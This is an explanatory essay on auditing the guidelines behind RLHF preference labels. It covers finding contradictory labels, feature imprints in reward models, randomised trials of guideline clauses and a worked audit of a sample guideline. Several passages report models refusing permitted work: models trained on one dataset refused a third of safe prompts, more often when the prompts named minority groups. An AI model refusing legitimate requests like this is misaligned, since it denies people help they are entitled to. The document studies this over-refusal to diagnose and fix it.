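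## Tracing faults back from labels and reward models

A developer can't always test a guideline before labelling starts, because the dataset may come from a vendor or an earlier project. Even a well-tested guideline can have faults that only appear over thousands of pairs. In both cases, the auditor has to work backwards from a pattern in the labels or in a reward model's scores to the clause that may have caused it. Several methods now find such patterns quickly, but showing that a clause is responsible is much harder and usually takes an experiment.

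### Identical words with different tags

If annotators label the same thing in two ways, at least one of the labels is probably wrong. Dickinson and Meurers used this idea in *Detecting Errors in Part-of-Speech Annotation* (2003) to search the Wall Street Journal articles in the Penn Treebank. A word can correctly have different tags in different contexts. For example, "can" is a verb in "I can play the piano" and a noun in "a can of beer". Different tags are suspicious when the surrounding words are the same too. The articles repeat the phrase "to ward off a hostile takeover attempt by two European shipping concerns", and annotators tagged "off" as a preposition in one place and as a particle in another.

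The algorithm has three steps:

1. List every word that has different tags in different places, and record where it occurs.
2. Extend each occurrence by one word to the left or right. Keep the longer string if it also occurs elsewhere with different tags.
3. Repeat the second step until no string qualifies.

This is fast enough for a large corpus because a long string can qualify only if a shorter string inside it did. The longest match was 224 words and contained ten words with conflicting tags, all of them errors.

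Dickinson and Meurers used two rules of thumb to separate errors from real ambiguity. Conflicting labels for a word are more likely to be an error if the matching string is long, and less likely if the word is at the edge of the string. For example, "joined" was the first word of a 37-word match, but one occurrence followed "has", which made it a participle instead of a past tense verb.

All 2,495 conflicts in strings of six words or more were checked, and 2,436 (97.6%) were errors. Of the 59 false alarms, 57 were at the edge of a string.

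In 140 of the 2,436 errors, the tags clearly should have matched, but the tagging guide didn't specify which tag was right. For example, annotators tagged "Brothers" in "Salomon Brothers" as a singular proper noun 42 times and as a plural one 30 times. These gaps in the guide account for about 6% of the errors, so in most cases the guide specified the tag and someone failed to apply it.

A separate check started from the guide instead of the corpus. One clause required annotators to tag hyphenated modifiers, such as "stock-index" in "stock-index futures", as adjectives. They did so 8,605 times, but tagged 2,466 hyphenated words before nouns as nouns, and most of those tags broke the rule. The clause is clear, but if annotators break it in up to a fifth of cases, it probably needs a more prominent place or a better example.

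### Near-identical pairs with opposite labels

Preference datasets seldom contain exactly the same two responses twice, so an auditor looking for contradictory labels can use embeddings to match similar comparisons. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. For each pair of responses, the auditor subtracts one embedding from the other, then looks for pairs with similar prompts and similar differences. Raters face nearly the same choice in two such pairs, for instance between a short answer and the same answer with a closing offer of help. The auditor lists the matched pairs on which raters made opposite choices.

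The warning about edges still applies. Two pairs may have the same final exchange but differ earlier in the conversation, where only one of the users asked for short answers.

Opposite preference labels are weaker evidence of a guideline fault than opposite tags, because careful raters can disagree about which response is better. Two independent labels conflict 48% of the time when 60% of raters prefer the same response, and still 21% of the time when 88% do. A single conflict therefore means little, and the auditor should compare conflict rates. If labels conflict on 45% of matched pairs where a clause about conciseness applies, and on 25% elsewhere, the clause is worth examining. Conflicts concentrated among particular raters suggest that they read the clause differently, while conflicts between labels from different dates suggest that the clause was revised.

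The search can't detect a bad guideline clause that everyone applies. It will also find less in data from AI raters because, as Dickinson and Meurers point out, a fully automatic tagger doesn't introduce the inconsistencies that people do.

### Comparing labels with other reward models

Reward models trained on other data can be used to check human labels. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) scored Anthropic's 2022 dataset with eight leading reward models. All eight contradicted the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and between five and seven did so on another 18.7%. Pairs where at least five models contradicted the label made up 39% of the harmlessness pairs but only 21% of the helpfulness pairs.

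To find out why, the researchers had three people rejudge 160 pairs and explain their answers. The three people could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The researchers then classified the causes of three kinds of problem: labels that all eight models and at least two people rejected, pairs in which at least two people judged both responses bad, and pairs on which the three people disagreed.

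| Cause | Models and people reject the label | People judge both responses bad | The three people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the original rater | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question of personal taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful, false or irrelevant | 18% | 75% | 4% |

When everyone rejects a label, the original rater most likely made a careless mistake. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys. When people judge both responses bad, the fault is usually in the responses. When people disagree with each other, they are usually applying different criteria or thresholds, which a guideline could settle. Auditors looking for faulty clauses should therefore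 spend the most time on those disagreements.

The percentages come from a small sample, and Yeh and colleagues deliberately gave their three annotators no strict definitions, so the annotators were almost certain to apply different criteria. Agreement among reward models doesn't prove that a label is wrong either, because all eight models may reject labels that correctly follow a developer's unusual standard.

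### Feature imprint

An auditor can also examine the reward model trained on the labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) studied two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier model was trained on three datasets, and the later one on those three plus Anthropic's.

They had GPT-4 Turbo label every response in Anthropic's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were "target" features that the developer wanted the model to learn, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were "spoiler" features that it might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted a regression to the rewards:

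reward = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error.

Each f is 1 if the response has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α accounts for the prompt's effect on the reward. The coefficient β is the feature imprint, which is how many points the feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The imprint of eloquence was thus already stronger in the earlier model, but an auditor who saw only the later model might blame Anthropic's instructions for it.

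An auditor applying this to a guideline would take the target features from its clauses and add any unwanted features that raters might reward. If a feature that no clause mentions has a large imprint, the cause could be the guideline's examples or raters filling a gap in its instructions. If a target feature has almost no imprint, raters may have ignored its clause, or the responses may rarely have differed in that feature.

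Revel and colleagues also measured "alignment resistance", the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the human rejected. For the later model, it was 26% of all 160,800 pairs. The paper's abstract could be read as applying this figure only to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human, but the definition and results use the whole dataset. The earlier model had also got most of these pairs wrong (18% of the dataset) and had got the rest right (8%).

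"Resistance" is a misleading name, since some of these pairs may have bad labels. If raters picked the better response 75% of the time, a perfect reward model would contradict 25% of their labels. GPT-4 Turbo's judgements support this explanation. Its verdict matched the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models matched it, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither did. These rates must exclude ties, because Revel and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo rated 73% of the dataset as showing no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

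### Recovering the rules that raters followed

SEAL can only test features that somebody thought to list. *Inverse Constitutional AI* tries to recover the rules from the labels themselves. Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce labels, and Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process in five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
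2. The algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle, chosen at random, from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs, and the algorithm counts how often the result matches the human label.
5. The algorithm keeps the principles that predict the labels best and apply to enough pairs.

One rule that emerged was to select the response with a numbered list. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons, the rule applied to only 12% of the pairs but predicted the label in 73% of those. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, it was right 72% of the time. These results would be useful to a developer whose guideline doesn't cover lists.

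Findeis and colleagues also tested the method on small artificial datasets with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs or lemon ice cream to raspberry. The principles it recovered often closely matched those rules. An auditor could run a similar check by planting a known rule in a copy of the dataset, since a method that misses the planted rule can't be trusted to find a real one.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) began with the responses instead of the labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data into a few simpler features, on the differences between responses' embeddings. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression then estimated how the feature affected a response's chance of winning, with length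 held constant.

The researchers distinguish measurable preferences (features that vary between the two responses) from expressed preferences (features that predict the label). If both responses to every prompt end with an offer of help, the dataset can't measure what raters think of such offers.

Movva and colleagues found that on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often when the other response was toxic. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities hardly changed. The experiment confirms that those labels had made the reward model unsafe, although it doesn't show why people voted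 as they did.

In Anthropic's dataset, raters marked down responses that complied with violent or illegal requests. A developer who combined that data with LMArena's votes would be mixing labels based on opposite rules, as if half of them came from a retired guideline.

### Audits of Anthropic's 2022 dataset

Some audits describe what a dataset contains without inferring rules. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 of Anthropic's examples into seven categories of human values and trained a classifier to label the rest. Information seeking and knowledge were the most common values, while justice and rights were the least common, at 1.76% of the full dataset.

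That figure is 1.76% among both the chosen and the rejected responses, and the other shares the paper reports are also nearly identical across the two sets. The classifier therefore seems to have detected what the conversations were about, not what raters preferred. The result is still useful for checking coverage, since a clause about rights would have applied to few pairs.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the harmlessness half of the project, in which crowdworkers had no definition of harm. They read about 4,200 conversations that raters had chosen as the less harmful option. Only 11.8% were acceptable, with the assistant refusing or explaining the problem. In 44.5%, the assistant was harmless because it failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

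Raters may have labelled these 43.7% of pairs correctly. They had to choose between two responses, and Chehbouni and colleagues believe that the other response in these cases was worse. If so, the fault lies in how Anthropic generated the responses. The guideline is more likely to be at fault for the useless replies, because raters judged only harm and no clause told them to prefer a clear refusal to nonsense when a pair offered both.

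The researchers then trained three small language models on the data with direct preference optimization. GPT-2 Large refused 0.1% of safe prompts after training on the helpfulness data alone, and 33.7% after training on the full dataset. The share of its outputs containing the word "sorry" rose from 0.1% to 20%, often in replies about not understanding the question.

Refusals of safe prompts also depended on whom the prompt mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" and 20% of those containing "older". When the researchers removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2%. A second model's rate also fell, while the third's rose slightly. Raters had no known instruction to treat these groups differently. More likely, crowdworkers trying to provoke the model often wrote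 about minorities, so the trained models came to associate those words with harm.

### Four explanations for the same pattern

Each of these methods finds a correlation, and a faulty clause is only one possible cause.

The sampled responses may be responsible for a fault in the labels. PRISM's raters had the same instruction as those for Community Alignment, the dataset presented in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. But Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed in content. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, whereas Community Alignment's came from one model prompted for diverse answers. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability also cut a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political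 centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that the emphasis on sustainability was usually irrelevant.

The fault may also come from the raters' own taste. Community Alignment's raters preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Hiring more raters who prefer paragraphs would shift the overall preference toward paragraphs, even if the guideline stayed the same.

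The AI model that labels the features can also create or distort a pattern. When Revel and colleagues relabelled 1% of their data with two smaller models, the new labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's on harmlessness, but some of the labels for eloquence and sentiment were completely uncorrelated. The imprint of eloquence could therefore look quite different with another labeller.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show causation and that several sets of principles may explain the same labels equally well. An unwanted pattern is still worth removing even when its origin is unknown, because a reward model can learn it regardless of where it came from. But a developer who rewrites the wrong clause in the guidelines will get the same pattern in the next batch of labels.

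Editing the responses gets a little closer to a cause. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The later reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and when the chosen response became less positive, the odds that the model would switch to the wrong response rose by 13%. These results show which changes affect the reward model's choices, but not where it learned to respond to them.

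### Randomising the guideline

To find out whether a clause caused a fault, the developer has to change only that clause. Suppose an audit finds that a reward model favours responses that end with an offer of help, and the guideline has a clause that seems to encourage such offers. The developer writes a second version of the guideline, replacing the clause with irrelevant text of the same length, and randomly assigns raters to the two versions. Both groups label the same pairs, and the developer trains a reward model on each group's labels, using the same starting model and settings.

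This test addresses the other three explanations. Random assignment makes the groups similar in taste, apart from chance differences. Both groups see the same responses, so sampling can't explain a difference between them. The test also doesn't need an AI model to detect the feature, because the developer builds the held-out pairs around it. The developer takes a few hundred responses and makes two copies of each, one with an offer of help and one without. Someone should check that the copies are otherwise identical.

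The gap between the two copies' rewards is the bonus that a reward model gives to the offer. If it averages 0.75 in the model trained under the original guideline and 0.10 in the other, the clause added about 0.65. To estimate how much two reward models would differ by chance, the developer can split each group's raters in half at random and train a model on each half. If models trained under the same guideline differ by 0.5, a difference of 0.65 isn't convincing evidence that the clause had an effect. Testing the models on other held-out pairs that the clause shouldn't affect will show whether its influence has spread.

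| Labels from the two groups | Bonus in the two reward models | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | The clause causes the preference |
| Different | Similar | The models had too few labels to learn the feature |
| Similar | Similar and large | Raters' taste, the sampled responses or the starting model |
| Similar | Different | Chance in training, so repeat it |

The number of raters matters more than the number of labels. The earlier estimate for a clause that half of the raters apply, about 100 labels per group, holds only if every label comes from a different person. If each rater labels 50 pairs, the result depends heavily on how many raters in the group happen to apply the clause, and each group needs roughly a dozen people, or 600 labels. More labels from three or four raters wouldn't solve this. Raters also shouldn't discuss cases with people in the other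 group, which Anthropic's favoured workers could have done on Slack.

Comparing the labels first can save money. If there are enough raters to detect a difference and the two groups still choose offers of help equally often, the clause probably isn't the cause, and there is little reason to pay for the thousands of labels that two reward models would need.

The test is much cheaper with AI raters, since the same model can label every pair under both versions. The developer should add a third version that rewords the clause without changing its meaning, because Rhodes found that even harmless rewording changes some answers. He and colleagues ran a similar comparison of guidelines with AI raters, but they changed the whole guideline at once and tested the resulting policies on general benchmarks. No published study seems to have randomly assigned human raters to two versions of a preference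 guideline and trained a reward model on each.

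## A complete audit, worked through

A developer would run the randomised test late in an audit, after cheaper checks had found a clause worth testing. *Example RLHF guidelines*, a short document from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data, can illustrate the whole sequence. It is a sample for customers to adapt, and no model is known to have been trained with it. Auditing it can therefore expose faults in the text and estimate what effects they would have, but can't show that they have done any harm.

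The full protocol has eight steps:

1. State the clause's purpose and whose judgement the labels should carry.
2. Rewrite the clause as conditions and preferences, and write down every reasonable reading.
3. Write pairs of responses that separate those readings, along with pairs that a repair shouldn't affect.
4. Predict how raters will label the pairs and what a model trained on the labels will do.
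5. Interview a few readers, then draft a rewording.
6. Randomly assign raters to the original, the rewording or a control text.
7. If the labels differ, train a reward model on each set.
8. Decide what to do with existing labels, and record the decision.

The audit can stop at the interviews if readers all understand the clause in the same way and their reading serves its purpose.

### The clause and its purpose

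Mercor's sample has raters rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". A helpful output follows the rater's instructions and helps with their task. An accurate one contains accurate information, doesn't mislead the user and includes everything relevant. A harmless one does no physical, mental or social harm.

The sample gives two purposes. One is to learn "which type of responses people prefer to see", which makes the raters a source of evidence in Coyne's sense. The other is to train a model that gives "helpful, accurate, and safe responses". The clause that fixes the order of priorities suits the first purpose badly, because raters who would put safety first can't express that preference while following it.

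Raters could read "in that order" strictly, so that a criterion matters only when the responses tie on every earlier one. Harmlessness would then decide a pair only if the responses were equally helpful and equally accurate. Raters could also read it loosely, so that helpfulness usually matters most but a large difference in harm can outweigh it. Mercor asks raters to explain any trade-offs, which suggests the loose reading. But in Mercor's only example of a trade-off, the more accurate but "somewhat harmful" response ranks above the less accurate, less harmful one.

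The auditor can report that the clause has two readings and that the strict one conflicts with the aim of safe responses, but should ask the developer before calling the decision to put helpfulness first a mistake. OpenAI made the same choice when it collected InstructGPT's training labels, partly because it feared needless refusals.

A separate problem is that the definition of accuracy includes completeness, so a longer response can win on accuracy without being any truer. The example rubric in Mercor's customer guide, *Writing great instructions*, grades accuracy and completeness separately, and the same split would work here.

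### Conflict cases and a prediction

The auditor next writes pairs on which the criteria conflict. In these four, the strict reading always favours response A:

| Request | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Sources for an essay | Ten sources, three of them invented | Four real sources |
| A plan to lose ten kilos in two weeks | A plan close to starvation | A slower, safer plan |
| A summary of a court case | Names the teenage victim | Leaves out the name |
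| A joke for a friend's birthday | Funny but slightly rude | Polite and dull |

The essay sources pair tests helpfulness against accuracy, and the diet pair tests helpfulness against harmlessness. The court summaries are about equally helpful, so that pair repeats the trade-off in Mercor's example. The joke pair checks for overcorrection, since a good repair would still favor the funny joke. The auditor needs about 20 pairs of each kind so that the result doesn't depend on one odd case.

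Readers should first judge each criterion separately, because some will say that a list with invented sources isn't helpful at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests collecting labels for individual rules whenever helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Separate labels cost more per pair, but the developer could later change the priorities without buying new ones.

The predicted value error is that the trained model will give dangerous answers as long as they are useful. Suppose raters split evenly on the diet pairs under the original clause, and choose the safer plan 60% of the time under a better one. The reward gap in favour of safety would rise from 0 to 0.41. If the reference policy gives the dangerous plan half the time, the best policy with β at 0.1 would also give it half the time under the original clause, but only about 2% of the time under the better one. With β at 0.5,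 it would give the dangerous plan 31% of the time under the better clause. A shift of ten percentage points in the labels is therefore worth detecting.

### The rewording and the trial

A modest repair keeps Mercor's order and adds an exception:

> If acting on a response, or publishing it, could seriously injure someone or do them lasting harm, rank it below any response without that risk, however helpful it is.

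Mercor's example also needs to change, or raters may copy it and ignore the exception. The trial tests the exception and the new example together. A control group sees the original clause with irrelevant text of the same length.

The number of judgements needed under each version follows from a standard formula:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² = 392.

The 0.10 is the shift to detect, from 50% to 60%. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a trial of two equivalent texts would show a difference only one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real ten-point shift four times in five. The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice when both responses are equally likely to win, and the 2 allows for sampling error in both groups. Using the smaller variance at 60% would reduce the answer to about 385. Detecting a five-point shift would take four times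 as many judgements, or 1,568.

That assumes one label per rater. If each rater labels m pairs and the correlation between one rater's answers is ρ, the required total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1 (a guess that a pilot should check), that factor is 1.9, so each version needs about 745 judgements, or 75 raters.

Suppose 75 raters per version each label ten pairs involving serious harm, five rude jokes and five lists of sources. Every result in this table is invented:

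| Choice counted | Original | Control text | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer response, serious harm | 50% | 51% | 62% |
| Funnier joke | 84% | 83% | 71% |
| Real sources | 46% | 47% | 45% |

With these invented figures, the exception raised the share of safer choices by 12 points, give or take 7. The control text made almost no difference, so extra length doesn't explain the change. The lists of sources were unaffected, as expected. But raters also marked down rude jokes, which the exception wasn't meant to cover. The developer should add that mild offence doesn't count as lasting harm, then test the new wording on fresh pairs before training any reward models. Otherwise the repair could produce the needless refusals that worried OpenAI.

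### Clarify, relabel, discard or keep

A developer may already have thousands of labels made under the old clause. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend different treatment for a label depending on what produced it. They would exclude or downweight answers from raters who had no real preference, improve the question if raters made up a preference on the spot, and fix the instrument if it distorted the answer. They would keep genuine preferences, including conflicting ones. The same approach gives four rules for guideline faults:

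| What the audit finds | Action |
|---|---|
| Consistent raters read a clause differently or find no clause that applies, and the developer wants one answer | Clarify the guideline |
| A revision changes the right answer for an identifiable group of pairs | Relabel that group |
| Both responses are bad, or raters keep changing their answers even under a clear clause | Discard the pair |
| Consistent raters understand the question alike but still differ, and the labels should record preferences | Keep every label |

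Vendors disagree about how freely to revise instructions. micro1's *Project Instructions* advises customers to add clarifications but avoid changing instructions, since a change means checking every completed task. Mercor expects instructions to keep changing. The developer needs to check everything only if it can't tell which pairs the clause affects. If the exception for serious harm applies to 2% of 50,000 pairs, the developer can relabel just those 1,000.

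Relabelling a sample first can show whether relabelling the whole group is worthwhile, provided that new raters label half the sample under the old guideline wording and half under the new. If labels change much more often under the new wording, the whole group needs relabelling. If they change equally often under both, the original labels were noisy.

Developers often discard pairs just because raters disagreed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an earlier dataset whose makers collected three to five annotations per sample and removed samples with large disagreements. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, discarded 23% of instances because the criteria were invalid, then 15% because the preferences conflicted. Removing disagreements makes a test set cleaner, but it can hide a fault in the guideline. If five raters each choose at random between a dangerous plan and a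 safe one, they will split three to two on 62.5% of such pairs, compared with only 8% of pairs where each rater has a 90% chance of choosing the better response. A filter that drops close votes would therefore remove most of the evidence about the clause but few of the easy pairs.

Lambert expects buyers to throw out more of a vendor's early batches than of its later ones, because both sides are still working out what they want at first. Version records could let buyers keep some of those early pairs.

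If Mercor's customer wants to know what people prefer, the data should keep every rater's label, including those that disagree. When raters who understand the question split almost evenly over naming the victim, training on all their labels gives a reward gap near zero, whereas training on the majority vote would turn a tiny lead into a strong preference.

### Which fault to fix first

An auditor can rank faults by how much harm the behaviour would do, how often the clause decides a label, and how hard the behaviour would be to reverse. For Mercor's sample, the ranking might look like this, with invented frequencies:

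| Fault | Severity | Labels decided | Reversing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm comes last | High | 2% | Hard: new labels and retraining, and injuries may be permanent |
| Useful falsehoods can beat the truth | Medium | 10% | Hard: new labels and fact-checking |
| Completeness counts as accuracy | Low | 25% | Easier: a penalty on length may help |

Ranking faults strictly by severity, then frequency, then reversibility would repeat the mistake in Mercor's clause, because a slightly more severe fault would outrank one that was a hundred times as common. A better rule is for the developer to start with any fault that could cause serious injury, however rare, and fix it before collecting the next batch of labels. The developer can then weigh severity against frequency for the rest and, when two faults rank closely, first fix the one that is harder to reverse.

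Frequency is only a rough guide to the effect on a model. In the OpenAI experiment where the policy refused every safe prompt, safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set. Publishing a dataset also makes its faults harder to reverse. Other developers have trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 labels, and a correction by Anthropic wouldn't change those models.

### Records

Much of this depends on records that developers can keep cheaply during labelling but can rarely reconstruct later. An audit needs four in particular.

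- **The guideline version on every label.** Mercor recommends numbering versions (1.0, 1.1, 2.0) and linking each completed task to one. Without that link, it warns, customers may train on outdated data or penalise "mistakes that weren't mistakes when the data was produced".
- **A change log with reasons.** Mercor suggests recording what changed and when. An auditor also needs to know why, because labels made before a repair may be wrong by the developer's own standard, while labels made before a change of purpose were right at the time.
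- **Raters' queries and the answers.** Mercor suggests a shared "clarification tracker" and warns that newcomers struggle to catch up when answers stay in Slack. Mercor's *Write great instructions* also recommends a running list of clarifications. An answer that settles a case is in effect a new clause, so the log should name the person who gave it.
- **Gold items with their authors.** These are pairs with an agreed label, which developers use to test raters. If the author misread a clause, raters who read it correctly will fail. Each item therefore needs an author, a reason and a guideline version, and preferably a second person who reached the same label independently.

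The software for this mostly exists. Scale AI, another data vendor, lists the chosen model, a rating and a written justification among the common fields in its preference data, and a version number could be added to these. The record should also show when a rater saw advice from an AI model. The annotation page for *PrivacyAlign* shows an AI-written comparison only after the rater has submitted a preference and an explanation, so the comparison can't influence the rater's first answer.

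Two established kinds of documentation cover part of this. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, record why someone made a dataset, how they collected and labelled it, and who will maintain it. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the same year, focus on people, including whose language the data contains and who annotated it. A data statement is more useful for checking whether raters could speak for a community, and a datasheet for finding out who corrects errors. Both usually describe a dataset as a whole, so neither replaces a version number on each label.

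### What an outside reviewer can change

Content moderation has an outside reviewer with no close equivalent in preference training. Meta's Oversight Board chooses disputed decisions about posts, rules on them and recommends policy changes. According to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, Meta funds the Board and has committed to carrying out its rulings on individual posts, but can disregard its policy recommendations.

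The Oversight Board has changed some of what Meta does. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credits its recommendations with Meta's decision to label content that AI had created or altered. The report also counts 317 recommendations since 2021, of which 74% were implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, work the company already did, which is a generous measure of influence. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Its appendix, which covers only some of these, lists 43 policy recommendations, and Meta classes six as complete, 34 as in progress and three as long term.

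Evidence of effects on users is thinner. mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog post about the Board's own figures, reports that Instagram posts with the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" rose 29% after a Board decision. The decision probably helped, but the number of protesters may have changed too. According to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*, Brussels campaigner Jan Penfrat thinks Meta's moderation has "rather got worse" since the Board began.

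Outside review can also come too late. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) describes 17 recommendations about Meta's January 2025 changes, made when the new rules were already in force. One asked Meta to assess whether the changes would have uneven consequences around the world. In preference training, a review that late would mean replacing labels and perhaps retraining a model, so outside reviewers would be most useful before labelling starts. Developers could still copy the Board's practice of publishing each recommendation and the company's progress on it.

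### Auditing from outside

Few developers give outsiders much to review. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, one of which is whether a company discloses the instructions it gives the people who produce its data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, although the researchers had also replaced more than half the indicators and made others stricter. IBM earned every point for disclosing how it built its model, including the one for instructions.

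Google, OpenAI and Meta scored zero on disclosing instructions. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records "Not disclosed" without giving a reason. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google cites a recommendation to give workers "verified instructions and/or training materials", but doesn't provide the instructions.

Google says it withholds the sources of its human data because detailed disclosure would help attackers reconstruct or manipulate the training data. This is a reasonable argument for withholding sources, but a weaker one for withholding instructions. Knowing a clause might help someone find requests it doesn't cover, but OpenAI and Anthropic already accept that risk by publishing long accounts of how their models should behave. Developers do have good reason to keep gold items from raters.

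Besides competition, developers have legal reasons for secrecy. Lambert notes that vendors' default contracts often prohibit customers from releasing what they buy. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about training data. But they found that companies under similar pressures disclosed very different amounts, and concluded that much of the secrecy is a choice.

Regulation only partly fills the gap. The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary of sources needn't explain what raters were asked to do. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* gave one of Meta's summaries a C for transparency. On a general page about its training data, Meta says only that labels "might show" things like safety or human ratings.

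Without the guideline or the labels, outsiders can still look for conflicts in published specifications, test how models behave, and examine open datasets and reward models. They can also interview former raters or study leaked documents, as journalists did with Facebook and Meta. These methods can show that a model has an unwanted preference or that a text is faulty. They can rarely trace the preference to the text, because the public specification may not be the text that raters used.

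Anyone could run the labelling half of the Mercor trial, since the clause is public. Three groups of 75 raters, each labelling 20 pairs, would produce 4,500 labels and cost $4,500 or more by Lambert's figures. An auditor would need the developer's cooperation to do the same for a commercial model, but not full publication. The developer could confidentially show the auditor every guideline version, the change log and a random sample of labels, then publish the auditor's findings with its own reply to each.
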